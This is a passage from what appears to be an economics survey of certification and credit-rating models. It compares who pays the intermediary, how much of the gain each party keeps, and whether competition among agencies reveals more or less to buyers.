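The agency sells to whoever will pay more. Suppose the owner holds nearly all the shares, is sure to sell early, and bears a cost of A²/2 for effort A. Without a rating, she makes no effort. With the firm-paid rating, she chooses effort of 0.75, which is worth 0.47 after the cost of effort. An investor's profit depends on how much uninformed trading there is to hide her own orders, and she outbids the firm once the standard deviation of uninformed orders exceeds about 0.63. So in liquid markets, the agency sells ratings that help investors trade instead of ratings that make owners work harder.

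This is only a partial argument against forcing rating agencies to charge investors. Chaigneau and Sahuguet assume that the agency applies its published method honestly whoever pays, but the usual complaint about firm-paid ratings is that agencies don't. The Gujarat audits show how badly that assumption can fail.

### Surplus and competition

| | What the client knows | What the decision maker sees | What the intermediary reveals | Its share of the gain in the example |
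|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizzeri | The value | Whether the client paid | Almost nothing | Practically all of 0.50 |
| Celik and Strausz | The odds of high quality | The price the client paid | All the client knows, no new facts | All of 0.333 |
| Corrao | The value, without proof | Whether the client took part, and its rating | Values below 2/3 | 0.292 of 0.418 |
| Ali and colleagues | Nothing | Only what the client publishes | A noisy score | At least 0.316 of 0.50 |
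| Chopra and Ely | The odds of high ability | Pass or fail | A pass for all the able and 73% of others | 0.521 of 0.573 |
| Chaigneau and Sahuguet, firm pays | Its own effort | The rating | A mixture of effort and fundamentals | All of the owner's gain, 0.47 |

Informed clients keep part of the gain when they value the same result differently. A bank with a better asset gains more from a good rating, and a more confident student expects to pass more often, so the intermediary must leave them a share. In Lizzeri's market every owner gains equally from a certificate, so no owner keeps any of the gain. Ali and colleagues' client has no private knowledge, but it still keeps a share because the intermediary has to guard against the possibility that buyers expect no one to publish.

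Whether competition would help buyers also depends on the assumptions. Lizzeri finds that competing intermediaries can end up revealing everything. The owner of an asset worth 0.90 keeps almost nothing under a monopolist's blank certificate, so a rival could win that client by charging 0.30 to publish the asset's value. Once the best owners leave, the blank certificate is worth less, so the next-best owners have a reason to leave too.

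Faure-Grimaud and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, because their intermediaries can't commit to silence. Their monopolist rates even poor firms at a loss, because each rating makes being unrated look worse and so lets the monopolist charge other firms more. Competing agencies can't afford this, so they rate fewer firms, and buyers learn less about the weak ones. Corrao treats the contract written for the client as a stand-in for competition, and in the bank example that contract also reveals less than the monopolist's. In Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model, the threat of a rival can lead an agency paid by the firm to change its weights to keep the rival out, and the owner then works less.
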